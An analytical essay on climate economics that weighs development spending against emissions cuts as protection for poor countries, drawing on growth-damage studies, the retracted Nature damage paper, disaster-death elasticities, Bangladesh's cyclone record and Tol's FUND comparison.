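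Tol (2025) argues in *Climate Determinism Reborn* that the whole approach is faulty. He calculates that, if Burke's curve is right, Nigeria's income per head would have grown by 2.6 per cent a year, instead of 1.3 per cent, without the past one degree of warming. By the same logic, Nigeria should have grown fast and Britain slowly at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when the world was cooler, but the opposite happened. A defender of the curve could answer that many other things held Nigeria back in 1800. But any figure for 2100 requires extending the curve just as far beyond the data in the other direction.

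Tol also objects to using the level of temperature, which has a long-run trend, to explain growth, which does not. Economists who use the yearly change in temperature instead find effects about a hundred times smaller. Their equation partly determines that result, because it allows warming to affect growth only while the temperature is changing. A fairer test includes both the level and the change. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) reports that Kalkuhl and Wenz (2020) included both and found that the level did not affect growth.

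The long-run projections for cold countries are also hard to believe. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses Burke's curve as one of several damage estimates, but warns that by the 22nd century the curve gives cold countries unreasonably large gains, which far outweigh the catastrophic losses of hot countries.

### A middle estimate

Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, argue that warming slows growth for years or decades but not forever. A hot country that invents less can still copy machines, seeds and medicines from abroad. In their model, a number between 0 and 1 measures how much a country builds on the world's best technology. At 0, the country relies entirely on its own progress, and permanent warming slows its growth permanently. Above 0, its growth eventually returns to the world's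 rate, but it ends up poorer than it would have been without the warming. As evidence, they point out that differences in growth rates between countries tend to fade even though differences in income tend to last.

They then studied temperature shocks from 1960 to 2019. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an unexpected extra degree reduced GDP by about 1 per cent that year. The loss was slightly larger five years later, partly because about a fifth of the temperature shock still remained. From this they project that 3.7°C of warming would leave world GDP 8 to 13 per cent lower in 2099.

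Their figures for sub-Saharan Africa show how much the dispute matters for Schelling's conjecture. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that income per head there would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year for 75 years, to 4.4 times today's level.

| Effect of warming | Loss of output by 2099 | Income as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| Level effect only | 5% | 4.2 |
| Long-lasting growth effect | 21% | 3.5 |
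| Permanent growth effect | 88% | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, Africans end the century poorer than they are now, so they never get the protection that growth would provide. In the other two rows, the region becomes much richer despite the warming. If Nath and colleagues are about right, warming weakens the growth argument but doesn't refute it.

A loss of 21 per cent is still large next to the cost of most climate policies. If losses are roughly proportional to warming, one degree less warming would save the region nearly 6 per cent of its income in 2099. The costly policy in the earlier break-even example reduced income by about 3 per cent after 30 years. Such a policy could pay for itself through growth alone if enough countries took part to prevent a whole degree of warming, although most of the gain would come late in the century. The projection also leaves out tipping points and coastal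 flooding. The economists call their projections for countries that are already hot "tenuous", because those countries will reach temperatures that no country in the data has experienced.

Bilal and Känzig (2024) get far bigger losses by using the temperature of the whole world instead of individual countries. They find that globally warm years bring more extreme weather and that 1°C of global warming reduces world GDP by 12 per cent, an estimate they have since raised to more than 20 per cent. In the 2024 version, they estimate a social cost of carbon of $1,065 per tonne, compared with the Biden administration's $190, and conclude that a country as large as the United States would gain from cutting its emissions even if it acted alone. But the world has only one temperature record, which provides much less evidence than a comparison of many countries. Tol adds that they forecast the damage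 from future warming as if people never came to expect it.

### The retracted study

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, projected in *Nature* that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049. A network of central banks and financial supervisors used the study to update its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The estimate was widely reported but has since been discredited.

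*Nature* published two critiques of the study in August 2025. One traced much of the result to faulty data from Uzbekistan. The study's projected loss of world GDP by 2100 was 62 per cent, about three times similar earlier estimates, but it fell close to those estimates when Uzbekistan was excluded. In the other critique, Christof Schötz argued that the study had understated its uncertainty and that its corrected results were not statistically significant.

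The paper was retracted on 3 December 2025, and PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change, will resubmit* (2025) says that a new version will be sent for peer review. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the revision lowers the estimated loss of income after 26 years from 19 to 17 per cent and widens the range of uncertainty. Schötz says the revision still ignores many links between regions. If two regions belong to the same economic zone, a bad year in both is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

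Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, calls the study fatally flawed and complains that the journal took more than 18 months to withdraw it. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* replies that policy should draw on many estimates, which together still favour faster action. Both can be right, because the case for emissions cuts doesn't depend on this study. Nobody should rely on its numbers unless a corrected version passes review.

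### Damage that later wealth cannot undo

A government can put off building a sea wall for ten years and, if it is richer by then, build a better one. Delaying emissions cuts is different because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. Fankhauser and Stern put the concentration of greenhouse gases in 2016 at the equivalent of more than 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, up from about 285 in the mid-1800s and rising by about 2.5 a year. At that rate, ten years' delay adds 25 parts per million, and faster cuts afterwards can slow the rise but can't remove what was added.

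A rich world could try to remove carbon dioxide from the air by planting forests or by capturing the gas and burying it, but this could be very expensive. In one model Tol describes, meeting the goals of the 2015 Paris agreement would involve subsidies for removal worth 15 per cent of world output. Tol doubts that any government would pay such subsidies.

The accumulation matters more if warming crosses thresholds. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases methane, which causes further warming. Fankhauser and Stern write that abrupt shifts of this kind become more likely above 2 to 3°C, and that some may come between 1.5 and 2°C. Civilisation developed while the global temperature stayed within about 1 to 1.5°C of its late 19th-century level. The Earth was last 3°C warmer some three million years ago, when the sea was about 20 metres higher.

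They think economic models understate these dangers, and they criticise one common version in which 5°C of warming costs only 5 to 10 per cent of GDP. DICE now includes an adjustment for tipping points, but it adds a loss of just 1 per cent of output at 3°C. On the other hand, we can't work out what 3°C of warming would cost just from knowing that humans have never lived through it. Tol points out that history's largest cities have flourished at average temperatures from 8 to 28°C. This shows that people can live well in many climates, but it is weak evidence that they could cope with rising seas, or with a change that comes faster than cities can move.

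Schelling worried about drastic changes too, and Burgess accepts that adaptation cannot prevent them. Their side can still argue that a poor country's own emissions barely affect the risk, so rich countries should make the cuts. Stéphane Hallegatte, the World Bank's chief climate economist, answers this in the Bank's *Getting it right on development*. If low- and lower-middle-income countries carried on as usual while everyone else moved to net zero, the world would still emit about 20 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2050, or 40 per cent of current emissions. Warming would go well above 2.5°C. So these countries can't all wait. But the group includes large emitters such as India as well as small ones such as Malawi, which could wait a long time without visibly affecting the total.

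What a country builds as it grows also affects its later emissions and the cost of cutting them. Fankhauser and Stern expected the world to invest $100 trillion or more in infrastructure over twenty years, about half of which have now passed. They attribute around 60 per cent of yearly emissions to building and using infrastructure, and they expected the urban population to grow from 3.5 billion to 6.5 billion by mid-century. If a city spreads out along motorways, its residents will depend on cars for generations, and making it compact later costs far more than planning a compact city from the start.

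Cheap clean technology will arrive later if everyone waits for it before cutting emissions. Engineers learn to make and install a technology cheaply by using it, and research tends to follow the path that earlier research took. Both effects weaken the argument that waiting makes cuts cheaper because technology improves.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reads Gates's memo as an argument about time. According to CFR's *Bill Gates’s Controversial COP Challenge*, an optimist about innovation may regard future emissions cuts as more or less assured, so it makes sense to spend the next dollar on a child who needs a vaccine today. Without that optimism, the choice depends much more on how one values a future life against a present one. Stern objects to valuing future people less merely because they are born later, and calls it "discrimination by date of birth". His objection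 strengthens the case for cuts, but it doesn't answer Schelling's main point, since Schelling favoured today's poor because they are poor.

### Cheap clean energy, and where it is still expensive

Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia Business School, answered Gates with an estimate of the deaths caused by emissions. *How to Measure Climate Progress* (Wagner 2025) attributes about 0.0002 deaths to each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today, or one death for every 5,000 tonnes. At that rate, the lifetime emissions of three or four Americans kill one person by the end of the century.

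That is a serious harm, but it does not by itself show that emissions cuts are a good way to save lives. Gates says Gavi's vaccines have cost about $1,160 per life saved. Going by Wagner's figure for deaths alone, emissions cuts would have to cost no more than 23 cents a tonne to match that. At $50 a tonne, each life saved costs $250,000. A full comparison would also include warming's other damage, such as the 0.04 per cent loss of yearly payroll that Wagner cites for each additional day above 32°C.

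Wagner believes that many emissions cuts are compatible with growth in poor countries. He attributes the rapid growth of solar power to "economics, not benevolence". Hallegatte writes that solar and wind power are now cheaper than coal and gas in most places. Even Tol, a critic of climate alarm, agrees that renewables undercut fossil fuels in a growing part of the energy market and that current climate policies have only a modest effect on development. He adds that energy makes up a small share of the economy, so a gradual move to more expensive energy can't do much harm. But he notes that the actual costs of climate policy have been close to the pessimistic end of model predictions.

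Some emissions cuts may even add to growth. Fankhauser and Stern cite evidence that inventions in clean technology help other inventors more than inventions in conventional technology do. They also estimate that dirty air kills close to two million people a year in China and India, and burning less coal would prevent some of these deaths. Hallegatte mentions a study estimating that cleaner air across China would raise productivity by 4.5 per cent. These benefits are local and arrive quickly, which counters the complaint that emissions cuts help only people far away in the future. But filters on chimneys would also clean the air, without reducing carbon dioxide. Cleaner air is therefore a good reason to give up coal where clean power costs about the same, but a weaker one where it costs much more.

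Burgess exempts cheap renewables from his criticism, and Gates wants all clean technology to become as cheap as the alternatives, so the remaining dispute is about how far emissions can be cut cheaply. Hallegatte warns that clean technologies need more capital and that many governments' finances are weak. The owner of a solar farm pays for nearly everything before it produces any electricity, whereas the owner of a gas plant buys much of the fuel year by year. High interest rates therefore raise the cost of solar power more than the cost of gas power.

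Poor countries often have to borrow at high rates, so cheap loans from abroad could do more to make solar power competitive there than another fall in the price of panels. A hypothetical solar farm costs $800 per kilowatt and produces 1,700 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt each year for 25 years. If the builder borrows at 4 per cent, the yearly repayment is about $51 per kilowatt, or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 12 per cent, the repayment doubles to $102, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If gas power costs 5 cents, solar is cheaper only at the lower rate.

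The example also leaves out demand for electricity at night. A country that gets a tenth of its electricity from solar can rely on its other power stations then, but getting most of it from solar requires storage or more power lines. Cement and steel also still cost more to make cleanly. Wagner expects clean versions of most such products to become profitable in time and mentions Brimstone, a company that plans to pay for lower-carbon cement partly by selling alumina from the same process. But a poor country that needs cement for housing this year can't wait ten years for a cleaner version that may be cheap by then.

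Some of the poorest people might be safer with more fossil fuel for a while. According to Hallegatte, 2.8 billion people cook with traditional fuels, and the smoke kills millions. A family that switches from wood to bottled gas burns a fossil fuel but breathes much cleaner air. Hallegatte says that the poorest countries must use more energy with or without climate change, and that whether a climate policy speeds up development depends on its design. A review he cites finds environmental rules about as likely to raise productivity as to lower it. A study of OECD countries, most of them rich, suggests that such rules help growth until they become too strict.

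### If growth does not reach the poorest

Projections in which economic growth protects people from climate change, such as the Climate Impact Lab's, have to assume that the growth will happen. Some of the countries with the most to gain from growth have had very little of it.

Burke and colleagues ran their projections with two growth forecasts. Climate change leaves 5 per cent of countries poorer in 2100 than they are today if growth is high, and 43 per cent if it is low. The second figure probably exaggerates the danger, since it depends on their disputed estimate of how warming affects growth and combines slow growth with very high emissions, even though a poorer world would presumably burn less fuel. The comparison is still useful because both forecasts include the same warming. Most of the additional countries end up poorer because they grow too little to offset the damage from climate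 change.

Emissions cuts help people whether or not their governments manage the economy well. They help most when growth has been slower than expected, because the same loss hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Supporters of growth can fairly reply that the danger of slow growth is a reason to work harder at growth, though their argument would be stronger if economists knew how to produce it reliably.

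In the earlier example of the poor farmer and the great-grandchild, a dollar spent on emissions cuts had to bring $10 of benefit to match a dollar given to the farmer if the great-grandchild earned $10,000, but only $2 if growth failed and the great-grandchild earned $2,000. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the threshold is about $3.30. A dollar is worth a tenth as much to the great-grandchild as to the farmer in the first case and half as much in the second, which averages 0.3, and 1 / 0.3 is about 3.3. Using the average income of $6,000 would wrongly put the threshold at $6, so accounting for the uncertainty about growth nearly halves the benefit that emissions cuts have to bring.

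The same reasoning supports anything else that would protect the great-grandchild if growth failed, such as research into heat-tolerant crops. A dollar given to the farmer still has one advantage, which is that we know the farmer is poor without having to forecast anything.

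## Whether higher incomes reduce harm from climate

Where growth does reach poor people, it protects them only if they or their governments use it to get things that keep them safe. Some of this protection comes without anyone thinking about the climate. A family that lives off one field loses half its income when drought halves the harvest. If a daughter takes a factory job that pays as much as the field normally earns, the next such drought costs the family only a quarter of its income. A clinic that opened to deliver babies can also treat the diarrhoea that spreads after a flood.

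### How money turns into protection

Households buy much of their own protection. A brick house can survive a storm that would flatten a bamboo one, and a family with electricity can run a fan. After a disaster, a farmer without savings, loans or insurance may have to sell his ox to buy food, and then harvest less the following year too. Fewer than one farm in ten in developing countries other than China and India had any agricultural insurance in 2020, according to the World Bank report *Rethinking Resilience* (Shilpi, Kahn and Berg 2025).

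Sea walls, drains and evacuations usually need a government that can raise taxes and run public works. Forecasts depend less on a country's own wealth. Shilpi and colleagues write that a four-day forecast is now as accurate as a one-day forecast was thirty years ago. A poor country can use forecasts from satellites and computer models that richer countries paid for, though someone still has to get the warnings to places such as fishing villages in time.

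Carleton, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, separate what people do before they know the weather from what they do once it arrives. A farmer chooses seeds and insurance before the season starts, and runs the irrigation pump when the drought comes. In simplified form, their equation is

effect of a warmer climate = direct effect of the weather + effect of people's responses to it + effect of what they built or bought beforehand

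Extra income lets people do more in direct response to the climate, and also buy more things that protect them from it but that they would want anyway. India, for example, will probably install a great many air conditioners however the climate changes. Carleton and colleagues use "adaptation" only for direct responses to the climate, so they treat income as an outside condition that shapes adaptation, but the air conditioners will cool people whether or not they count as adaptation.

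Higher incomes don't automatically protect people from climate harm. A tenant who could lose the house next year has little reason to strengthen its roof, and a farmer who has never heard of a drought-tolerant seed won't buy it. Protecting some people can also leave others worse off. According to Shilpi and colleagues, measures against flood damage in Dhaka can push up house prices and drive poor people into the areas most likely to flood.

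In *Understanding the adaptation deficit* (2014), Samuel Fankhauser and Thomas McDermott divide the advantage of rich countries into two parts. The "demand effect" is that richer people want and pay for more safety from the climate. The "efficiency effect" is that the same spending buys more safety in a rich country, because other things there, such as engineering and inspection, work better. Suppose a poor country spends $2 per person a year on flood defences, and each dollar prevents $3 of damage. If its income triples and it spends $10 per person at the same rate of return, it prevents $30 of damage instead of $6, and the extra $24 is the demand effect. If its engineers and inspectors also improve, so that each dollar prevents $4 of damage, the further $10 is the efficiency effect.

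The distinction matters for policy because demand should rise automatically with income, whereas a government might be able to improve efficiency before its country is rich. Fankhauser and McDermott tested both ideas on tropical cyclones and floods, using records from the reinsurance company Munich Re. In their working paper, they reported a uniformly strong demand effect and an efficiency effect that varied a lot between countries. Efficiency tended to be lower where governments spent less, incomes were more unequal and governance was bad. In their later 2014 article, they claimed strong evidence only for the demand effect. This supports Schelling's argument, although the efficiency effect may still exist.

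### Deaths in disasters

A disaster kills an average of 332 people in a low-income country and 105 in a high-income one, according to *Report on human cost of natural disasters*, which uses the international disaster database EM-DAT. Gill's figures showed that poor countries don't simply have more disasters. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, had already found the same in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002, and found that fewer people died in the richer ones. He concluded that economic development provides "implicit insurance against nature's shocks", but deaths were also lower in democracies and in countries with better institutions.

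Skidmore and Toya (2005), in *Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters*, which appeared in a journal in 2007, tried to separate income from the things that usually come with it. They used disasters of all kinds, earthquakes included, in 151 countries from 1960 to 2003. Their equation was roughly

log of deaths = b × log of income per head + effects of schooling, trade, banking and government size + population, land area and type of disaster

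One estimate of the income elasticity of disaster deaths is −0.15, so a country with twice the income would have about 10 per cent fewer deaths per disaster. In the same study, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 9 per cent fewer deaths.

Mercer and Reed (2013) reproduced these results exactly from the original data, then tested their robustness by updating the figures, adding disasters up to 2009 and changing the comparison in several ways. The last three rows of the table cover countries with at least five disasters.

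| Version of the estimate | Elasticity | Change in deaths if income doubles | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.15 | −10% | Yes |
| Updated and extended to 2009 | −0.10 | −6% | No |
| Allowing for worldwide changes over time | −0.32 | −20% | Yes |
| Comparing each country with itself | −0.59 | −34% | Yes |
| Both of these together | −0.11 | −7% | No |

Comparing each country with itself over time removes lasting differences between countries, such as geography. But forecasts and medicine improved everywhere while most countries grew richer, so the comparison also attributes that progress to income. Adjusting for worldwide changes alone removes the shared progress but not the lasting differences. Only the last row adjusts for both, and little of the income effect remains.

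The estimate in that row is too imprecise to show that income makes no difference. Its margin of error runs from about −0.5 to +0.3, which just about includes the elasticity of −0.5 that Pielke used for illustration. The database is also biased against finding an effect. If a rich country evacuates its coast and a storm kills nobody, the storm may not count as a disaster, so the data would leave out the country's success. Mercer and Reed tried to correct for this by treating very low death counts as uncertain. Income still had no statistically significant effect, but they admit that the correction is ad hoc.

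The trend over time looks much more encouraging. *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) measures deaths as a share of the people exposed to each hazard and economic losses as a share of the output exposed. Between 1980–89 and 2007–16, the average death rate fell by a factor of 6.5 and the loss rate by a factor of nearly 5. Both rates were lower in richer countries, and the benefit of extra income was greatest among the poorest.

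*Report on human cost of natural disasters* describes an upward trend in deaths instead, reaching an average of more than 99,700 a year between 2004 and 2013. The 2004 Asian tsunami, Cyclone Nargis in 2008 and the 2010 Haitian earthquake account for many of those deaths, but the trend was upward even without them. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Formetta and Feyen left out tsunamis and earthquakes and measured deaths per exposed person, which can fall while total deaths rise if more people live in dangerous places. Their measure is closer to vulnerability, but a fall in it could come from better forecasts as easily as from higher incomes, since forecasts improved and incomes rose over the same decades.

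### Deaths from heat

The evidence that income matters is stronger for heat. The Climate Impact Lab's projections build on *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2022). The lab's economists collected death records from regions of 40 countries and measured how many more people died in years with more very hot or very cold days. They also estimated how this effect varied with a region's income and usual climate. Extreme days killed fewer people where incomes were higher, and hot days killed fewer where people were used to heat.

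The table gives their projections of the extra deaths from climate change in 2100, under very high emissions.

| What changes by 2100 | Extra deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| The climate only, with today's incomes | 221 |
| The climate and incomes | 104 |
| The climate, incomes and people's adaptation to a hotter climate | 73 |

These figures are far larger than the lab's worldwide figures for 2050, partly because they assume much more warming. Higher incomes remove more than half of the deaths, and adapting to the heat removes another 31 per 100,000. The economists put the cost of adapting, which includes cooling and working fewer hours in the sun, at the equivalent of 12 deaths per 100,000, bringing the total burden to 85. Even the 73 deaths per 100,000 in the last row would amount to 36,500 a year in a country of 50 million people.

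The model estimates the benefit of income by comparing richer regions with poorer ones. If richer regions also have better hospitals for some other reason, the estimate wrongly includes the hospitals' effect. The death records include none from sub-Saharan Africa, so the lab has to use growth's apparent effect elsewhere to infer how it would protect people there.

American history gives more direct evidence about one form of protection, home air conditioning. *Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2016) found that the effect of a very hot day on deaths in the United States fell by about 75 per cent over the 20th century, with almost all of the fall after 1960. The paper attributes essentially all of this fall to home air conditioning. People buy air conditioners when they have more money, so this supports the claim that income protects. But Americans in 1960 were already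 much richer than most people in hot countries are now. Whether people buy and use air conditioners also depends on the prices of the machine and of electricity, and either can fall without any growth in the buyer's income.

### Losses of property

Growth can increase property losses because there is more to destroy. It can also change where people choose to live. Kellenberg and Mobarak (2008), in *Does rising income increase or decrease damage risk from natural disasters?*, argue that risk may rise with income before it falls. A labourer on $1,000 a year may be willing to move to a slum on a flood plain if jobs in the city pay three times as much. On $10,000 a year, the same person might pay extra for a house on higher ground, and the city might have built drains by then.

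In data on many countries over time, they found that the risk from floods rose with income until income per head reached $5,044 a year, and then fell. The turning point was $4,688 for windstorms and $3,360 for landslides. They found no such pattern for earthquakes or extreme temperatures, where people's choice of location has less influence on the danger. If these turning points are about right, growth could temporarily make floods and storms more harmful in the countries Schelling wanted to protect.

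Formetta and Feyen found the opposite at low incomes, where extra income was associated with the steepest fall in vulnerability. The results may differ because the studies measured harm differently. Formetta and Feyen divided harm by the number of people, or the amount of output, in danger, so a million people moving to a flood plain would not in itself raise their measure. Kellenberg and Mobarak did count the added harm from such moves. A coastal city's total losses can rise because the city has grown so much, even as each resident becomes safer.

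Mercer and Reed also looked at economic damage as a share of GDP, and here income mattered in nearly every version. For all countries together, their elasticities range from −1.6 to −4.0, compared with Skidmore and Toya's −0.1. An elasticity of −1.6 for the share means about −0.6 for damage in dollars, so dollar losses would fall as a country grew. They suggest that a disaster's severity largely determines how many people it kills and that foreign aid can make up for poor medical care, whereas sturdier buildings and roads reduce material damage.

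I would not put much weight on the size of these estimates.

An elasticity of −4.0 would mean that doubling a country's income cut the share of GDP it lost by 94 per cent, which is hard to believe. Damage figures exist for fewer than half of the disasters with death counts, and Skidmore and Toya themselves warned that the figures were unreliable. Income also appears on both sides of the equation, because damage is measured as a share of GDP. If a country's statisticians understate its GDP, the country looks both poorer and harder hit, even if income has no effect on damage.

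More recent work mostly suggests that higher incomes reduce harm from climate. In their 2026 review, Kala and colleagues conclude that higher incomes reduce the effects of floods on economic activity, heat on deaths, and temperature on conflict.

### Falling harm and unchanged sensitivity

*Are We Adapting to Climate Change?* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a given amount of heat or other extreme weather does less harm than it used to, across 21 outcomes including crop yields, economic output and deaths. Sensitivity to the climate had clearly fallen for six outcomes and clearly risen for five. The other ten showed no statistically significant change.

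The same outcomes can still improve greatly. Imagine a city where 20 people die on an ordinary day, and a very hot day raises deaths by 10 per cent, or two people. Over thirty years, vaccines and clean water halve the ordinary number to 10. A very hot day still raises deaths by 10 per cent, which is now one person. If the city used to have 10 very hot days a year and now has 30, yearly deaths from very hot days rise from 20 to 30, while total yearly deaths fall from 7,320 to 3,680.

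| | Then | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the extra heat | 7,300 | 3,650 |
| Extra deaths from very hot days | 20 | 30 |
| All deaths | 7,320 | 3,680 |

People in this city are far safer than before, although heat kills more of them. Burgess and his co-authors would emphasise the bottom row, where the effect of development is many times larger than that of the climate. Burke and his colleagues are interested in the 10 per cent, which hasn't changed. A hot day used to kill two people and now kills one, so sensitivity to heat has halved if it is measured in deaths but has stayed the same if it is measured as a percentage.

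The finding is still a problem for Schelling's conjecture. The world became much richer over the decades that Burke and his colleagues studied. If income strongly reduced the harm from a given hazard, sensitivity should have fallen for more than six of the 21 outcomes. A supporter of the conjecture could reply that much of the best data comes from countries that were already rich, where another thousand dollars of income adds little safety. People may also have had little reason to prepare while warming was still slight.

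Hong, Ng and Xu (2025), in *The Return to Adaptation in a Changing Climate*, find that people prepare for disasters when they have reason to. They studied cyclones in 109 countries and unusually hot summers in 139, from 1980 to 2019. On average, growth was about 0.9 percentage points lower in a year with a cyclone, after allowing for investment, and about 0.8 points lower in a year with a very hot summer. They then estimated how dangerous each country would have seemed to people who revised their beliefs after every disaster. A disaster did less damage when several had struck in the preceding years and people had reason to expect another.

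A second storm may do less damage because people learned from the first, or because the buildings that went up after it are newer and stronger. To separate these explanations, Hong and colleagues compared countries where one disaster is a good predictor of another with countries where it is a poor one. Damage declined most where disasters were most predictive, as we would expect if people are learning. They estimate that without this kind of adaptation, average income in 2019 would have been 6.5 per cent lower in countries exposed to cyclones and 4 per cent lower in those facing extreme heat.

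Their results are compatible with those of Burke and his colleagues, because protection that rises after a run of disasters may lapse in quiet years and leave no long-run trend. The results also weaken the link between income and protection. How closely disasters cluster is unrelated to how developed a country is, so much of this protection seems to come from experience. But acting on experience costs money, so income may still matter. The study is also still a working paper.

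### Income or the things that come with it

A poor country that wants to be safer needs to know whether to pursue income itself or the schools, honest officials and public programmes that rich countries tend to have. Comparisons between countries don't help much. Fankhauser and McDermott associate low government spending with less efficient protection, whereas Skidmore and Toya found smaller losses in countries with smaller governments. In Mercer and Reed's stricter comparisons, neither the size of government nor schooling had a statistically significant effect on deaths.

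Holding schooling and banking fixed while income changes also creates a problem. If higher incomes let parents keep their children in school, and educated adults respond better to warnings, then income has saved lives, but the equation counts this as an effect of schooling, so the income figure alone understates what growth does. But a government that provides good schools while incomes are low can get that part of the protection without waiting for growth.

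Cohen and Dechezleprêtre (2022), in *Mortality, Temperature, and Public Health Provision*, studied Mexico, where cold and mildly cold days cause most temperature-related deaths. These deaths were twice as likely among the poorer half of the population. Public health insurance for people without other cover saved at least 1,600 lives a year from cold weather. The insurance didn't make its members much richer, so this protection came from a deliberate policy. But Mexico is a middle-income country, and a much poorer government might not have been able to pay for the insurance.

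### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh fell sharply while the country was still poor. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, 2012) gives tolls of 500,000 in the 1970 cyclone (other estimates are nearer 300,000), almost 140,000 in the 1991 cyclone and 4,234 in Cyclone Sidr in 2007. Income per head roughly doubled between 1970 and 2007. At Pielke's elasticity of −0.5, that doubling would have reduced 500,000 deaths to about 354,000. Income alone could explain the whole fall only if the elasticity were about −7, far larger in magnitude than any estimate in the studies of disaster deaths.

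Haque and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to early warnings, cyclone shelters, evacuation plans, embankments, coastal forests and greater public awareness. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern and colleagues, 1993), a survey covering 1,123 people in the affected area, suggests why shelters matter so much. Nearly 22 per cent of those who did not reach a concrete or brick building died, while everyone who took refuge in one survived. The sample wasn't random, but the difference is very large. A family can get that protection by growing rich enough to build a brick house, or the government can provide it for far less per person by putting up one strong building for the whole village.

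Shelters and warnings can't explain the entire difference, because the three cyclones were not identical. The height of the sea when a storm comes ashore depends on the tide and the shape of the coast as well as the wind. Growth must have helped too, because it meant more people had radios, phones and solid houses. Foreign donors paid for many of the shelters, so some of the protection came from growth in other countries.

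Six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar, which was also poor. The military government did little to warn or evacuate people, and the delta where the storm struck had little experience of severe cyclones. Income can't explain much of the gap between Sidr's 4,234 deaths and Nargis's 138,000. Experience and government action are more likely explanations, although two storms are too few to say how much each mattered.

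Shelters do little to protect crops, cattle or houses, and Cyclone Sidr still caused about $1.7 billion of damage. Heat may be harder for a poor government to deal with than cyclones. A family can spend a night in a crowded shelter but can't live there through a hot summer, and very few households in Bangladesh own an air conditioner.

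## Whether a dollar of development protects more than a dollar of emissions cuts

Comparing growth with emissions cuts is harder than assessing a cyclone shelter, where a government can find out the cost and roughly how many people will fit inside. Growth changes people's health, homes and jobs at once, while avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide slightly reduces many kinds of harm worldwide for a very long time. Economists use integrated assessment models to make the comparison, but in 2011 Anthoff and Tol knew of only one, FUND, that described in any detail how income affects climate damage.

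DICE cannot test the claim, because its damage formula fixes the elasticity at 1:

damage = income × f(temperature)

where f is the share of income that people lose at a given temperature. If that share is 3 per cent, an extra dollar of income always adds 3 cents of damage, even if people would really have spent it on bed nets. Some economists have suggested leaving income out of the formula, but growth then has no effect on damage at all, which is again an assumption.

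### How FUND links damage to income

FUND calculates each kind of damage separately and adds them up. Warming increases malaria and diarrhoea, but deaths from both fall quickly as incomes rise and health care improves. In the model, heat kills only older people in cities, so heat deaths rise as a country grows richer, because people live longer and move to cities. Richer households also use more air conditioning, which makes a hotter climate more expensive. Farm losses grow more slowly than income, while the loss of species and wetlands grows faster, partly because richer people value nature more.

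The elasticity for a whole region is the average of the separate elasticities, weighted by each one's share of the damage. Suppose that a poor region suffers $70 of damage from disease, with an elasticity of −1, and $30 from lower harvests, with an elasticity of 0.5. The overall elasticity is

0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.55

so growth reduces damage. Decades later, disease has declined and harvests have suffered more, and the shares are 20 and 80 per cent. The elasticity is now +0.2, and growth increases damage, although nothing about either kind of damage has changed except its size.

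### Tol's comparison

Tol used an early nine-region version of FUND in a working paper that became a 2005 journal article. He lowered emissions slightly in the model to estimate how much damage a tonne of carbon does in each region, then estimated how climate damage would change if the money for those cuts went into development there instead. This let him avoid estimating how much emissions cuts in rich countries slow growth in poor ones.

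The result depends on the cost of cutting a tonne of emissions. Tol tried $1 per tonne of carbon, for a very modest climate policy, and $20 (about $5.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide), roughly the cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The table gives the climate damage that one dollar avoids at a 1 per cent pure rate of time preference. A minus sign means that the dollar increases the damage.

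| Where the damage occurs | $1 on development there | $1 on cuts at $1/tC | $1 on cuts at $20/tC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $1.75 | $1.46 | 7 cents |
| Latin America | 8 cents | 66 cents | 3 cents |
| South and South-East Asia | −8 cents | −3 cents | −0.2 cents |
| China and other centrally planned Asian economies | −41 cents | −28 cents | −1 cent |
| Whole world | | $3.77 | 19 cents |

In Africa, a dollar of development protects slightly more than a dollar of very cheap emissions cuts and 24 times as much as a dollar of cuts at $20. Most of the gain from development comes from better health. At a 3 per cent rate of time preference, a dollar of development avoids only 63 cents of damage, and a dollar of cuts at $20 avoids 3 cents.

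In Latin America, neither development aid nor emissions cuts provide much protection, though cuts at $20 protect slightly more than aid if the rate is zero. Tol nevertheless writes that the hypothesis that aid works better is "strongly accepted" there, which seems to overstate the result.

In this version of FUND, development increases vulnerability in Asia for two reasons. First, warming helps Asian farming, but farming shrinks as a share of the economy when a country grows. Second, richer Asians suffer more from heart and lung disease brought on by heat. The second reason fits poorly with the later death records, in which hot days kill fewer people where incomes are higher. If FUND is wrong that heat deaths rise with income, growth in Asia may protect people.

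The first four rows count only harm to the region itself. A donor who cares about people everywhere should compare development with the last row. At $20 per tonne, a dollar removes 0.05 tonnes of carbon, and

0.05 × $3.77 ≈ $0.19

so it avoids 19 cents of damage worldwide. Development in Africa does about nine times better than that, but development in Latin America does less than half as well. The two options are equal for Africa when cutting a tonne of carbon costs $2.15, or about 59 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide. Almost no real climate policy is that cheap, so on Tol's numbers Africa is the place to spend the dollar.

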